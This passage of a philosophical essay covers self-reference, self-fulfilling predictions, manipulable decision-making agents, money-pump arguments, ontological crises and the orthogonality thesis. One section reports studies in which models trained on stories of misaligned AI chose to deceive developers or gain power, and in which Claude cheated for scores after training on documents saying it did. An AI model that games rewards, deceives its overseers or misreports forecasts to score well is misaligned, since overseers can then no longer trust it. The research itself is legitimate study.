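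The mathematician William Reinhardt conjectured that the first combination was consistent, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) explains that the proof was hard because Carlson's machines know that they are truthful, and that it required careful analysis of the arithmetic of infinite ordinal numbers.

Alexander's machine was easier to build. For each number n, he writes down a set of axioms that includes arithmetic and an axiom saying that the machine knows exactly the statements program n outputs. A program that depends on n can list the consequences of these axioms. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that for some n, program n outputs exactly the consequences of the axioms for that n. The axiom about the machine's program is then true, and the machine knows it. Everything else the machine knows is also true, but Alexander has left "whatever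 I know is true" out of what it knows. He had already found this trade-off in his doctoral research, and *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) contains a version of the construction.

Knowing that another machine is truthful is less of a problem. Alexander describes a series of machines in which each knows the programs of them all. Each also knows that the machines before it in a suitable ordering are truthful, though it doesn't know that it is truthful itself.

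### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose has defended versions of the argument since 1989. Suppose that a machine M produces exactly the mathematics that a mathematician can know. M can't prove its Gödel sentence if it is consistent, but the mathematician can see that the sentence is true. She therefore knows something that M doesn't produce, so she is not M. Since M could be any machine, she is not a machine.

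The standard reply is that she can't simply see that the sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning only shows her that if M is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and M can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, she has to know that M is consistent. But if she is M, then by Gödel's second theorem she can't prove that. By assuming that she knows it, Lucas assumes that she can do something M can't, which is what he set out to show.

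Smullyan's native illustrates the mistake. He says, "You will never believe that I'm a knight", this time to a reasoner whose beliefs are all true. We can work out that he is a knight, since if he were a knave, she would believe him to be a knight and would be wrong. The reasoner knows as much logic as we do, but she can't reach this conclusion because we know that her beliefs are all true and she doesn't. Anyone with the same information about us would have the same advantage over us. For example, Lucas could not consistently believe the sentence "Lucas will never believe this sentence", but a suitably informed machine could.

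Lucas answered that we do know that we are consistent, because an inconsistent thinker would believe anything, and we don't. But people don't draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs, so a person can hold contradictory beliefs for years without coming to believe that 0 = 1. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, believed that his system for arithmetic was consistent until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

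Mathematicians have good reason to think that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, and machines can too. A machine can work in a stronger system that proves PA consistent, or it can come to trust PA from experience, as a logical inductor does.

Penrose relies on mathematicians' confidence that their own methods are sound. If this confidence amounts to knowledge, Reinhardt's result implies that a mathematician who is a machine cannot know which machine she is. In 1967, Paul Benacerraf had drawn a similar conclusion from Lucas's argument. But Carlson's result shows that a machine can know both that it is truthful and that it is a machine. The mathematician could therefore be the machine M and know that she is consistent without knowing that M is consistent, because she does not know that she is M.

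## Beliefs and predictions that make themselves true

In *The Will to Believe* (1897), William James describes a climber in the Alps who can escape only by making a dangerous leap. If he is confident, he will jump well and probably land safely, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate and probably fall. James concluded that the climber should believe he can do it, because the belief helps to make itself true. The cure at Smullyan's sulphur baths was supposed to work the same way.

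Let q be the climber's credence that he will land safely, and let f(q) be his actual chance of doing so if he jumps with that credence. His credence is correct if f(q) = q. Such a credence is a fixed point, a belief or prediction that is correct given its own effects. The same analysis works for a forecast, with q as the announced probability.

### One correct credence, several, or none

Suppose that a climber with credence q in his own success has a chance f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q of succeeding. He then succeeds 20 per cent of the time if he has no hope and 80 per cent if he is certain. The only fixed point is 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. If he starts with a credence of 0.9, his true chance is 0.74. If he lowers his credence to 0.74, his chance falls to 0.644, and if he keeps adjusting his credence to match, it falls to 0.586 and so on towards 0.5. If he follows James's advice and becomes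 certain that he will succeed, he has the best chance of succeeding, but his certainty is inaccurate because that chance is only 80 per cent.

A steeper curve can have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast take their money out, which makes a run more likely. If the newspaper announces the probability p, the true probability is

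f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts would be correct. The forecast of 0.6 is unstable, because correcting a forecast slightly above or below it moves the forecast further away. If the newspaper announces 0.7, the true probability is 0.718, and repeated corrections raise the forecast to 0.9. If it announces 0.5, the true probability is 0.476, and repeated corrections lower the forecast to 0.1.

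If the climber's curve has this shape, he can be accurate with a credence of 0.9 or with a credence of 0.1. He can't decide between them using evidence about his legs and the width of the gap, because each fits the evidence once he holds it. This is the best case for James, since the climber can choose the belief that will probably save his life without believing anything inaccurate. But he can choose only among the outcomes that the curve allows. If the gap is thirty metres wide, f(q) is practically zero for every q, so he will almost certainly fail to cross however confident he is.

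If the curve jumps, there may be no correct credence. Suppose f is 1 for credences below one half and 0 for all others, so that a worried climber always lands safely and a hopeful one always falls. Any credence below one half should then have been 1, and any other should have been 0. Likewise, anyone who told the contrary agent at the two doors what it would do turned out to be wrong.

If f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, it must have a fixed point, a forecast q for which f(q) = q. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the difference f(q) − q is at least 0 when q is 0 and at most 0 when q is 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal 0 for some q, and there f(q) = q. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts about any finite number of outcomes. They add that the fixed point is unique if a change in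 the forecast always changes the true probabilities by less than some fixed fraction of that amount, as in the climber's first curve.

The theorem doesn't help anyone find the fixed point. Suppose we replace the jump with a steep straight line that falls from 1 at q = 0.49 to 0 at q = 0.51. Now exactly one credence is correct, 0.5. But a climber who starts at 0.9 and keeps correcting his credence will go to 0, then to 1, then back to 0, and never settle.

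### Believing that one is reliably wrong

The curve with the jump also describes a person who is reliably wrong. Suppose Nora learns that whenever she is confident about whether a stranger is lying, she is mistaken. If she is confident that he is lying, she can infer that he isn't, but if she then becomes confident that he isn't, she can infer that he is. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish an anti-reliable faculty like this, which tends to give wrong answers, from an unreliable one, which does not track the truth very well. They argue that a person should respond very differently to learning that she is anti-reliable than to learning that she is unreliable, and they prove limits on how far she can reasonably consider herself mistaken about a subject.

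There is a limit to how often a person can consistently expect her own judgements to be wrong. Suppose Nora is 90 per cent confident that a stranger is lying, and knows how confident she is. She is mistaken only if he isn't lying, so she can't consistently think it more than 10 per cent likely that she is mistaken. Over ten such judgements, she should expect to be wrong about one. Her friends can expect her to be wrong about eight, and they may be right, but she can't consistently expect this herself. If they convince her, she has to become less confident that strangers are lying, and then she is no longer confidently wrong.

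Egan and Elga conclude that it is never rational to believe oneself an anti-expert. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, denies this for agents like us, and describes cases in which the belief makes real people more rational. The belief could help a gambler whose hunches about horses are nearly always wrong. He may be unable to stop having them, but he will lose less if he takes them as evidence for the opposite. Egan and Elga could reply that his considered opinion is then the opposite of his hunch, and that he doesn't think his considered opinion is reliably wrong. Their conclusion seems right for an agent that knows all its credences and can revise them at once, but people often can't do either.

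Future beliefs are also easier to distrust than present ones. A man may expect that after five pints he will be sure he is fit to drive, and he has good reason now to ignore that future certainty. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argues that someone whose present credence differs from the credence she expects to have later doubts herself, which is not the same as being incoherent.

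### Predicting one's own choice

An agent that predicts its own action also decides what to do. Suppose a diner reasons that she will have the fish because she expects to have it. Her expectation gives her no reason to have the fish, and she could have reasoned the same way about the soup. Her case resembles the truth-teller sentence, "This sentence is true," which can consistently be either true or false. If she instead always orders something she doesn't expect to order, she can't correctly predict her order, much as the Liar sentence, "This sentence is false," can't consistently be true or false.

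Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, takes this kind of analogy between truth and choice as his guide. He proposes that rational choice must be acyclic, meaning that the grounds for a choice may not lead back to the choice itself. An agent therefore can't use a prediction of its own choice as a ground for making that choice. The principle blocks some paradoxes about decisions, but Gaifman also defends it directly, on grounds of coherence. He also discusses the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a box according to what it expected the player to choose.

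The principle permits most self-prediction. The diner may skip the starter because she expects to order a pudding, since the pudding is a separate choice. The climber may decide to jump partly because he is confident of landing safely. He is predicting how the jump will go, not whether he will decide to make it.

An agent that lets its forecast of an action affect the choice can be at the mercy of whoever supplies its beliefs. In 2026 Abram Demski described how this happens to an agent with three features:

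- It rates an action by the outcome it expects on the condition that it takes that action.
- Its beliefs are calibrated, so the probabilities it assigns are the true ones, including those of its own actions.
- It never takes an action that it gives a probability of 0.

Suppose this agent faces the two doors, with £1 behind the left door and £10 behind the right. If we make it certain that it will go left, it has no rating for the right door, as before, so it goes left. If we make it certain that it will go right, it goes right. Its belief is correct in both cases. With any credence in between, it can compare the doors, and it goes right. So if q is its credence that it will go left, f(1) = 1 and f(q) = 0 for every other q. Both 1 and 0 are fixed points, and the agent's initial belief determines which one it reaches. Making the agent certain that it will take any other available action would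 likewise get it to take that action, however bad.

Demski argues that the agent could have gone right and would have done better, so its belief that going right was impossible does not justify its choice. He also thinks the example is fair to the agent, because agents that learn from experience have a similar problem. They have little evidence about actions they rarely take. If an agent starts out wrongly convinced that one of these actions is disastrous, it will avoid that action and never discover its mistake, much as a spurious proof keeps an agent from taking the ten-dollar bill.

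Demski considers three responses. The first is to leave the agent as it is and accept the problem, which he regards as a real defect. The second is to give the agent a "trembling hand", so that it takes every action with at least some tiny probability and can therefore rate them all. He likes this because it resembles learning by trial and error, though the security guard's rare random thefts showed that an occasional action can be a poor guide to a policy. The third is to require calibration about everything except the agent's own actions. The agent could then be certain that it will go left and still go right, provided it is correct about what each door leads to. This comes closest to Gaifman's principle, because the forecast no longer restricts the choice. But the usual formula gives no expected outcome for an action with probability 0, so the agent would have to get that information some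 other way.

### Why rewarding accuracy is not enough

Someone who forecasts other people's behaviour can have a similar influence over them. In Stuart Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors*, a donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000, but first asks it to predict how much he will give. He then tears up the cheque and writes one for £1 less than the prediction, so the only correct prediction is £0. A more generous donor gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, so the only correct prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque doesn't affect either answer. If the generous donor also gives nothing to anyone who predicts more than £1,999,999, no prediction is correct.

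Armstrong admits that real donors hardly ever behave like this. He thinks most self-fulfilling predictions concern matters that could easily have gone either way, as in politics. But he expects bigger effects when a prediction suggests a new course of action. Suppose a company makes a profit of £100,000 a year, and a trusted AI predicts zero for next year. The owner may give up and close the company, which confirms the prediction. If the AI predicts £10 million, she may cancel everything except the one risky project that could earn that much, and the money freed up may make that project succeed.

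One might hope to deal with this by rewarding predictors for accuracy. Researchers usually do that with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best average score by reporting what she believes. An example is the quadratic rule. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it doubles the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and subtracts the squares of both her probabilities. Applied to the bank, it gives these results:

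| Announced probability of a run | True probability of a run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The forecast that probably saves the bank and the one that probably ruins it are equally accurate and get equal scores. A forecaster who cares only about her score would instead falsely announce that a run is certain, because that makes the outcome more predictable.

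Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0. In their simulation of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities. With only two outcomes, one can design a scoring rule that makes the best forecast as accurate as one likes. But such a rule must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, as if a human expert earned millions for precision near two thirds and a few cents near one half. If there are several fixed points, the rule will still steer the forecaster to the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily good accuracy.

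They also discuss training methods that repeatedly adjust the forecast, each time treating the outcome as given. Under suitable conditions these methods reach a fixed point, but which one depends on accidents such as where training began, just as the newspaper's forecast ended up at 0.9 when it started at 0.7 and at 0.1 when it started at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues think this may be safer, because the predictor isn't choosing among fixed points to serve a goal. But since every fixed point is accurate, there is still no reason to expect the one the bank's customers would prefer. The customers would need to use the predictor only where there is one fixed point and it is acceptable, or ask it what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

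### Training a model on descriptions of AI

Language models learn from text, some of which describes AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. Some researchers worry that a model trained on these descriptions will come to behave as they describe, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by building models that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on.

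Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI with a blocklist, which removed about 9 per cent of the documents. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, research papers and science fiction. In one model's synthetic documents, an AI in a difficult situation chose a harmful action, and in the other's it chose a good one.

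The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, for example because it involved deceiving the developers or gaining power. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

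| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The stories of aligned AI had a large effect, even in situations they didn't cover. The evidence that stories of misaligned AI make models misaligned is weaker. Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding those stories made a difference of only 6 percentage points, and none in situations they didn't cover. A model choosing at random would take the misaligned action half the time, so the 51 per cent could reflect indifference more than a preference for misbehaving.

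Companies normally train a model further before releasing it, to make it helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues did this and also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. But the model trained on text about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model. According to the *Alignment Pretraining* post that announced the study in December 2025, harmless further training then moved the models back towards their earlier rates. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random starting points. They also acknowledge that two-option questions are a crude test and that their models were too small for realistic tasks.

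OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, took up the last of these problems. OpenAI trained versions of a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents about either aligned or misaligned AI. A third version skipped this step. All three then had reasoning training, but no safety training. On the questions from the original study, they ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic tests, in which the models chatted with users or carried out tasks, the models trained on the two sets of documents showed no consistent difference. In one chat test, the model trained on stories of misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on stories of aligned AI. OpenAI calls these results preliminary and notes that using different documents, using more of them, or adding them earlier might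 have worked better.

This fits a criticism made before Tice and colleagues published their study. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argued that later training influences a model's behaviour much more than the text it first learns from. Its main evidence was an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude, the company's model, on documents claiming that Claude often cheats to get high scores. Claude then cheated more, but even simple further training on its behaviour removed most of the effect. The lasting benefit of the aligned stories in the small models counts against the strongest version of this criticism. No one yet knows whether that benefit would last in a large model with full safety training, because OpenAI left safety training out.

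Any influence these documents had came from training, not from their truth. They described invented events, and the two sets showed AI systems making opposite choices in similar situations, yet each set could change a model. A true report about an AI system would have had no effect on these models if the researchers had left it out of the training data. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* points out that if the method works, the documents end up describing the model accurately. They become accurate because training has changed the model to match them.

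## Whether a sentence can fix what an agent wants

Training on a text can change what a model does, but a sentence might determine what an agent wants more directly. Anyone whose desires are consistent might logically have to want certain things, a programmer might write a goal as a sentence and build an agent to pursue it, or a moral truth might motivate everyone who recognizes it.

### What consistency requires

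In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences are orderly enough for a utility function to describe them. Their theorem is about lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four axioms, which apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z:

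- **Completeness:** X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- **Transitivity:** if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- **Independence:** if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity:** if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1, pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function has a higher expected value for whichever of two lotteries the agent prefers.

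Suppose a doctor assigns 1 to her patient's survival and 0 to his death, while a poisoner assigns the reverse. One drug gives the patient an 80 per cent chance of surviving and another gives him 30 per cent. The doctor rates the drugs at 0.8 and 0.3, the poisoner rates them at 0.2 and 0.7, and both satisfy the axioms. More generally, if u describes one agent's preferences, −u describes an agent with every preference reversed, and by the theorem that agent also satisfies the axioms. The axioms therefore require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another, but they don't restrict which outcomes it ranks highest.

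### Paying for what one already has

The usual argument for the axioms is that an agent that violates them can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who could be a full professor on $5,000 (A), an associate professor on $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor on $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. She has been promised A, but for $20 the dean gives her C instead. For another $20 he changes C to B, and for another $20 he changes B back to A, which leaves her with the job she was first promised and $60 less.

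An academic who knew the dean's plan would escape. She would foresee that accepting B leads to paying for A again, so she would stop at C, which she prefers to A anyway. Gustafsson therefore gives the dean a better plan, which works even if she knows all of it. He makes up to three offers, and stops as soon as she accepts one:

1. Keep A and pay $20.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

If she reached the third offer, she would take C. At the second, she would therefore be choosing between B and C, so she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus $20. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays the $20, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

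Gustafsson doesn't think anyone is likely to meet such a dean, but he holds that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. Still, the argument only gives the academic a reason to stop preferring in a circle. It gives her no reason to put any particular post first, and the dean's scheme would not work on the poisoner.

### Whether an agent must be able to compare everything

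Completeness is the most disputed axiom. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and one's long-lost wedding album. Someone exactly indifferent between them would choose the egg if a dollar were added to it. A person who still prefers neither after the dollar is added has what Thornley and Gustafsson call a preferential gap. No utility function describes this person's preferences, because it would have to give the album the same number as the egg both with and without the dollar.

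Suppose she owns the egg and a dollar. She swaps them for the album, which she doesn't like any less, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. She has lost a dollar, but her preferences didn't require either swap. Thornley points out that she can avoid all such losses by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She won't accept the egg alone once she has turned down the egg and the dollar. If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming, this rule never makes her act against a preference.

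Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind. By the time of the second swap, the egg with the dollar is no longer available, and he thinks a rational agent should ignore it as a sunk cost. She should instead be careful earlier, and refuse any step that might leave her worse off and can't leave her better off. He then shows that an agent who is careful in this way can still be exploited. Suppose she owns the egg and receives up to four offers, which again stop when she accepts one:

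1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. She would accept the third, because refusing might mean paying a dollar more for the album and can't get her anything she prefers to the album. At the second she would be choosing between the album and the egg less $2, and she might choose either. So she pays $1 at the first offer, because refusing might cost her $2 and can't lead to anything she likes better.

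Thornley's rule blocks this scheme too. Once she has refused to pay $1 she will not pay $2, and once she has refused a free swap she will not pay for one, so she can safely refuse the first offer. The rule applies only after she has turned down something better than the egg alone. If she were offered just the egg or the album, she could still take either, so the rule does not amount to a new preference for the album over the egg.

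Thornley's point seems enough for artificial agents, though Gustafsson may be right that a perfectly rational person would ignore offers that have lapsed. A programmer can have an agent keep a list of what it has refused, and the agent loses nothing it values by consulting the list, so avoiding exploitation doesn't force it to have a utility function. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, and Gustafsson claims only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity. Even if Gustafsson is right about every axiom, the axioms require only that the agent have a utility function, which could be any utility function.

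### Paperclips, staples and a digit of pi

A programmer can choose the goal instead, and the goal may depend on a fact that the agent doesn't know yet. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes if a certain far-off digit of pi is even, and the number of staples it makes if the digit is odd. It has enough wire for 100 paperclips or 120 staples.

Before working out the digit, the agent assigns a credence of 0.5 each to even and odd. Paperclips then have an expected utility of 50 and staples 60, so it starts making staples. If it finds that the digit is even, paperclips have a utility of 100 and staples 0, so it switches to making paperclips.

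The agent's behaviour changes because its beliefs change, while its utility function stays the same. The amount of wire it would give up to learn the digit shows this. If it could learn the digit before starting, its expected utility would be 110, the average of 100 and 120, instead of 60, so it would give up as much as 45 per cent of its wire to find out. An agent that simply wanted paperclips would give up none. And if someone later persuaded our agent that it had made a mistake and the digit was odd, it would go back to making staples. The digit determines what satisfies this agent only because the goal mentions the digit, and it affects what the agent does only through what the agent believes.

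*Value Convergence Through Rational Inquiry* makes a similar point about goals such as "promote human flourishing". These goals refer to complicated properties that an agent has to investigate, and a rational agent can't believe whatever it likes about those properties. Inquiry can therefore greatly change how such an agent acts. It has no such effect on an agent that wants only paperclips and already knows what a paperclip is.

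An agent can act on a goal that depends on a fact it can't prove. Suppose the goal is to make paperclips if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and staples if it isn't. If PA's axioms are true, PA can't prove or disprove its own consistency. But if the agent's credence that PA is consistent is 0.99, the wire has an expected value of 99 as paperclips and 1.2 as staples. The agent can therefore keep making paperclips forever without being certain that this achieves its goal.

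A goal can also depend on a sentence whose truth value nothing settles. Suppose the agent's goal is to make paperclips if the truth-teller ("This sentence is true") is true, and staples if it is false. On Kripke's theory, the truth-teller is neither true nor false, so neither condition holds. The agent will still do something, but its goal doesn't determine what.

### Goals whose terms stop referring

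Even a plain goal can fail if it is about things that turn out not to exist. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The sentence stating its goal has not changed, but the agent can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's list of what exists.

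One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal by the agent's own inputs, such as the readings on a reward channel, which don't change when its model of physics does. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders wanted something to happen in the world, and the readings are only a stand-in that the agent may find a way to manipulate.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. His program looks for translations between the two models, one in each direction, that bring each model's predictions about movements and observations as close as possible to the other's. The best result from ten runs matched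 the ends with the ends, and matched the new middle position to each of the old inner positions with probability about one half. The agent's goal therefore becomes standing at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as one would hope.

If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same result would make the second position in the new corridor worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5. Nothing in the original goal implied that the middle position was half as good. That value came from the translation method, which De Blanc describes as ad hoc and too slow for large models. A different method could have given the agent a different goal from the same sentence.

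### Giving utility to propositions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) thinks part of the trouble comes from a common view that a utility function computes a number from a complete physical description of a world. On this view, if an agent cares about beauty and the world is made of quarks, its utility function must be able to identify beauty from a description of the quarks.

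Demski prefers a theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent gives probabilities and utilities directly to propositions it can think about. These can be about tables as well as quarks, and none has to describe a whole world. The utilities must fit together as averages. If X and Y can't both be true,

U(X or Y) = (P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y)).

For example, suppose a sunny picnic has a probability of 0.3 and a utility of 10, and a wet one has a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 0. Then "we have a picnic" has a utility of 3/0.4, or 7.5.

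This might matter in the digit of pi example because the digit is the same in every possible world. If it is even, the agent with the conditional goal assigns every complete world the same utility as an agent that simply wants paperclips, yet only the first agent starts by making staples. The two agents do assign different utilities to the proposition "the digit is odd and I make 100 paperclips".

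Demski's own example is an agent that gets 10 for pressing a button on any day, and −10 if it never presses it. No program can compute this utility from a complete history of the world, because after any number of days without a press, the answer could still be 10 or −10. But an agent can estimate the utility as it goes along. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on day one, 1/8 on day two, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. If day one passes without a press, the probability of "never" rises to 2/3 and the expected utility falls to about −3.3. After a second day without a press, it falls to −6. Pressing the button now gives a utility of 10, so the agent presses it.

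A reviewer of Demski's post objected that the estimates are easy to compute here because the probabilities are simple. If the button is pressed on day n only when a randomly chosen program halts after n steps, no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed. The reviewer also thinks the theory only hints at how to solve De Blanc's problem, since it doesn't explain how an agent should revise its utilities when its concepts change. Both complaints seem fair, though Demski presents his proposal as a sketch.

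The proposal allows goals that refer to themselves. Suppose an agent gets 1 if the sentence "My expected utility is below 0.5" is true, and 0 if it is false. Its expected utility is then its credence in that sentence, so the sentence is true exactly when that credence is below 0.5. A logical inductor's credence in such a sentence approaches 0.5, so an agent that reasons like a logical inductor can assign the goal an expected utility of about 0.5 without contradicting itself.

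An agent that can rate a goal may still fail to achieve it. Demski notes that if waiting has some benefit, an agent based on logical induction might put off pressing the button forever, believing every day that it will press it eventually. No number of days without a press refutes "I will press it some day", so the agent can want this sentence to be true and never stop believing it, even though it is false.

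### Intelligence and final goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom, who named the thesis, uses "intelligence" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He thinks an extremely intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

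"Almost" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, especially if it can modify itself. In that case the content of the goal does constrain the agent, because the goal is about the intelligence the agent uses to pursue it. A commenter on *General purpose intelligence*, a forum post defending the thesis, pointed out that there are more possible rankings of worlds than finite descriptions, so most rankings can't be written down. The commenter suggested a weaker thesis, that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, so is a much more intelligent agent with the same goal.

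Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves open whether an intelligent agent is rational in a richer sense. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, and many would agree. But the man could still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, because he could be very good at planning around this preference.

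As the post explains, anyone who denies the thesis must hold that there is some goal no efficient real-world algorithm can pursue. This is a strong claim about a goal such as counting sand, since a system that plans well for one purpose can apparently use much the same methods for another. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values, which classical decision theory takes for granted. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can't be evidence for the separation, since it doesn't describe how any real mind develops, but a combination of intelligence and values can be possible even if it is unlikely to arise.

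### Moral truths that motivate

Some moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, expect intelligence to lead to good goals. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is correct and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also observes that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, even when they are obliged to obey them. An agent could therefore discover its obligations and break them, which makes it hard to conclude that the AI will adopt the objective values.

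The argument needs a premise to connect moral belief with motivation. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, sets out a version that he credits to Olle Häggström:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. We can know them, so a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any human) would know them.
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
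4. A superintelligence would therefore be motivated to act morally.

Line 3 is a strong form of moral internalism. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics favoured moral realism and 41 per cent favoured internalism. He thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so probably fewer accept both. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, which a machine might not be.

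Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument and still rejects the conclusion. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and have no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she is making genuine moral judgements when she says "I ought to". If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong. As with Peter and his vixens, one can protect a necessary link by denying that whoever breaks it really has the belief or concept in question, but this doesn't change what the machine does.

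A realist could reply that this machine lacks some knowledge and so is not a superintelligence. She may be right by that standard, but the machine might still predict and plan better than any human, and the orthogonality thesis is about those abilities. Line 3 also doesn't imply that an agent always acts on its moral motivation. As Bostrom observes, the agent could have other desires strong enough to override it.

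Another objection is that people reconsider their final goals, so a more intelligent machine should be able to as well. Dung agrees that it could but doubts it would have any motive to. If all it wants is paperclips, giving up that goal would normally mean fewer paperclips. A person who changes her deepest aims may have had other wants that her old aims served badly. Dung also suggests that people and machines may differ in this respect.

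### What would settle the dispute

Proving moral realism or internalism would not settle whether a sentence can fix what an agent wants, since both are compatible with a brilliant machine that makes no sincere moral judgements. Gewirth's argument, which starts from action rather than intelligence, would show at most that the machine is inconsistent. Dung thinks an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to show that an agent can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities without having particular final goals.

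Peter Railton has suggested something close to this. He points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, a system that lacked moral sensitivity would tend to be worse at other things too. This would make an immoral superintelligence less likely, though Railton doesn't claim it is impossible. Dung replies that understanding what is right is different from wanting to do it, so the hypothesis would have to cover wanting as well. A machine might need to understand human morality very well just to predict what people will do.

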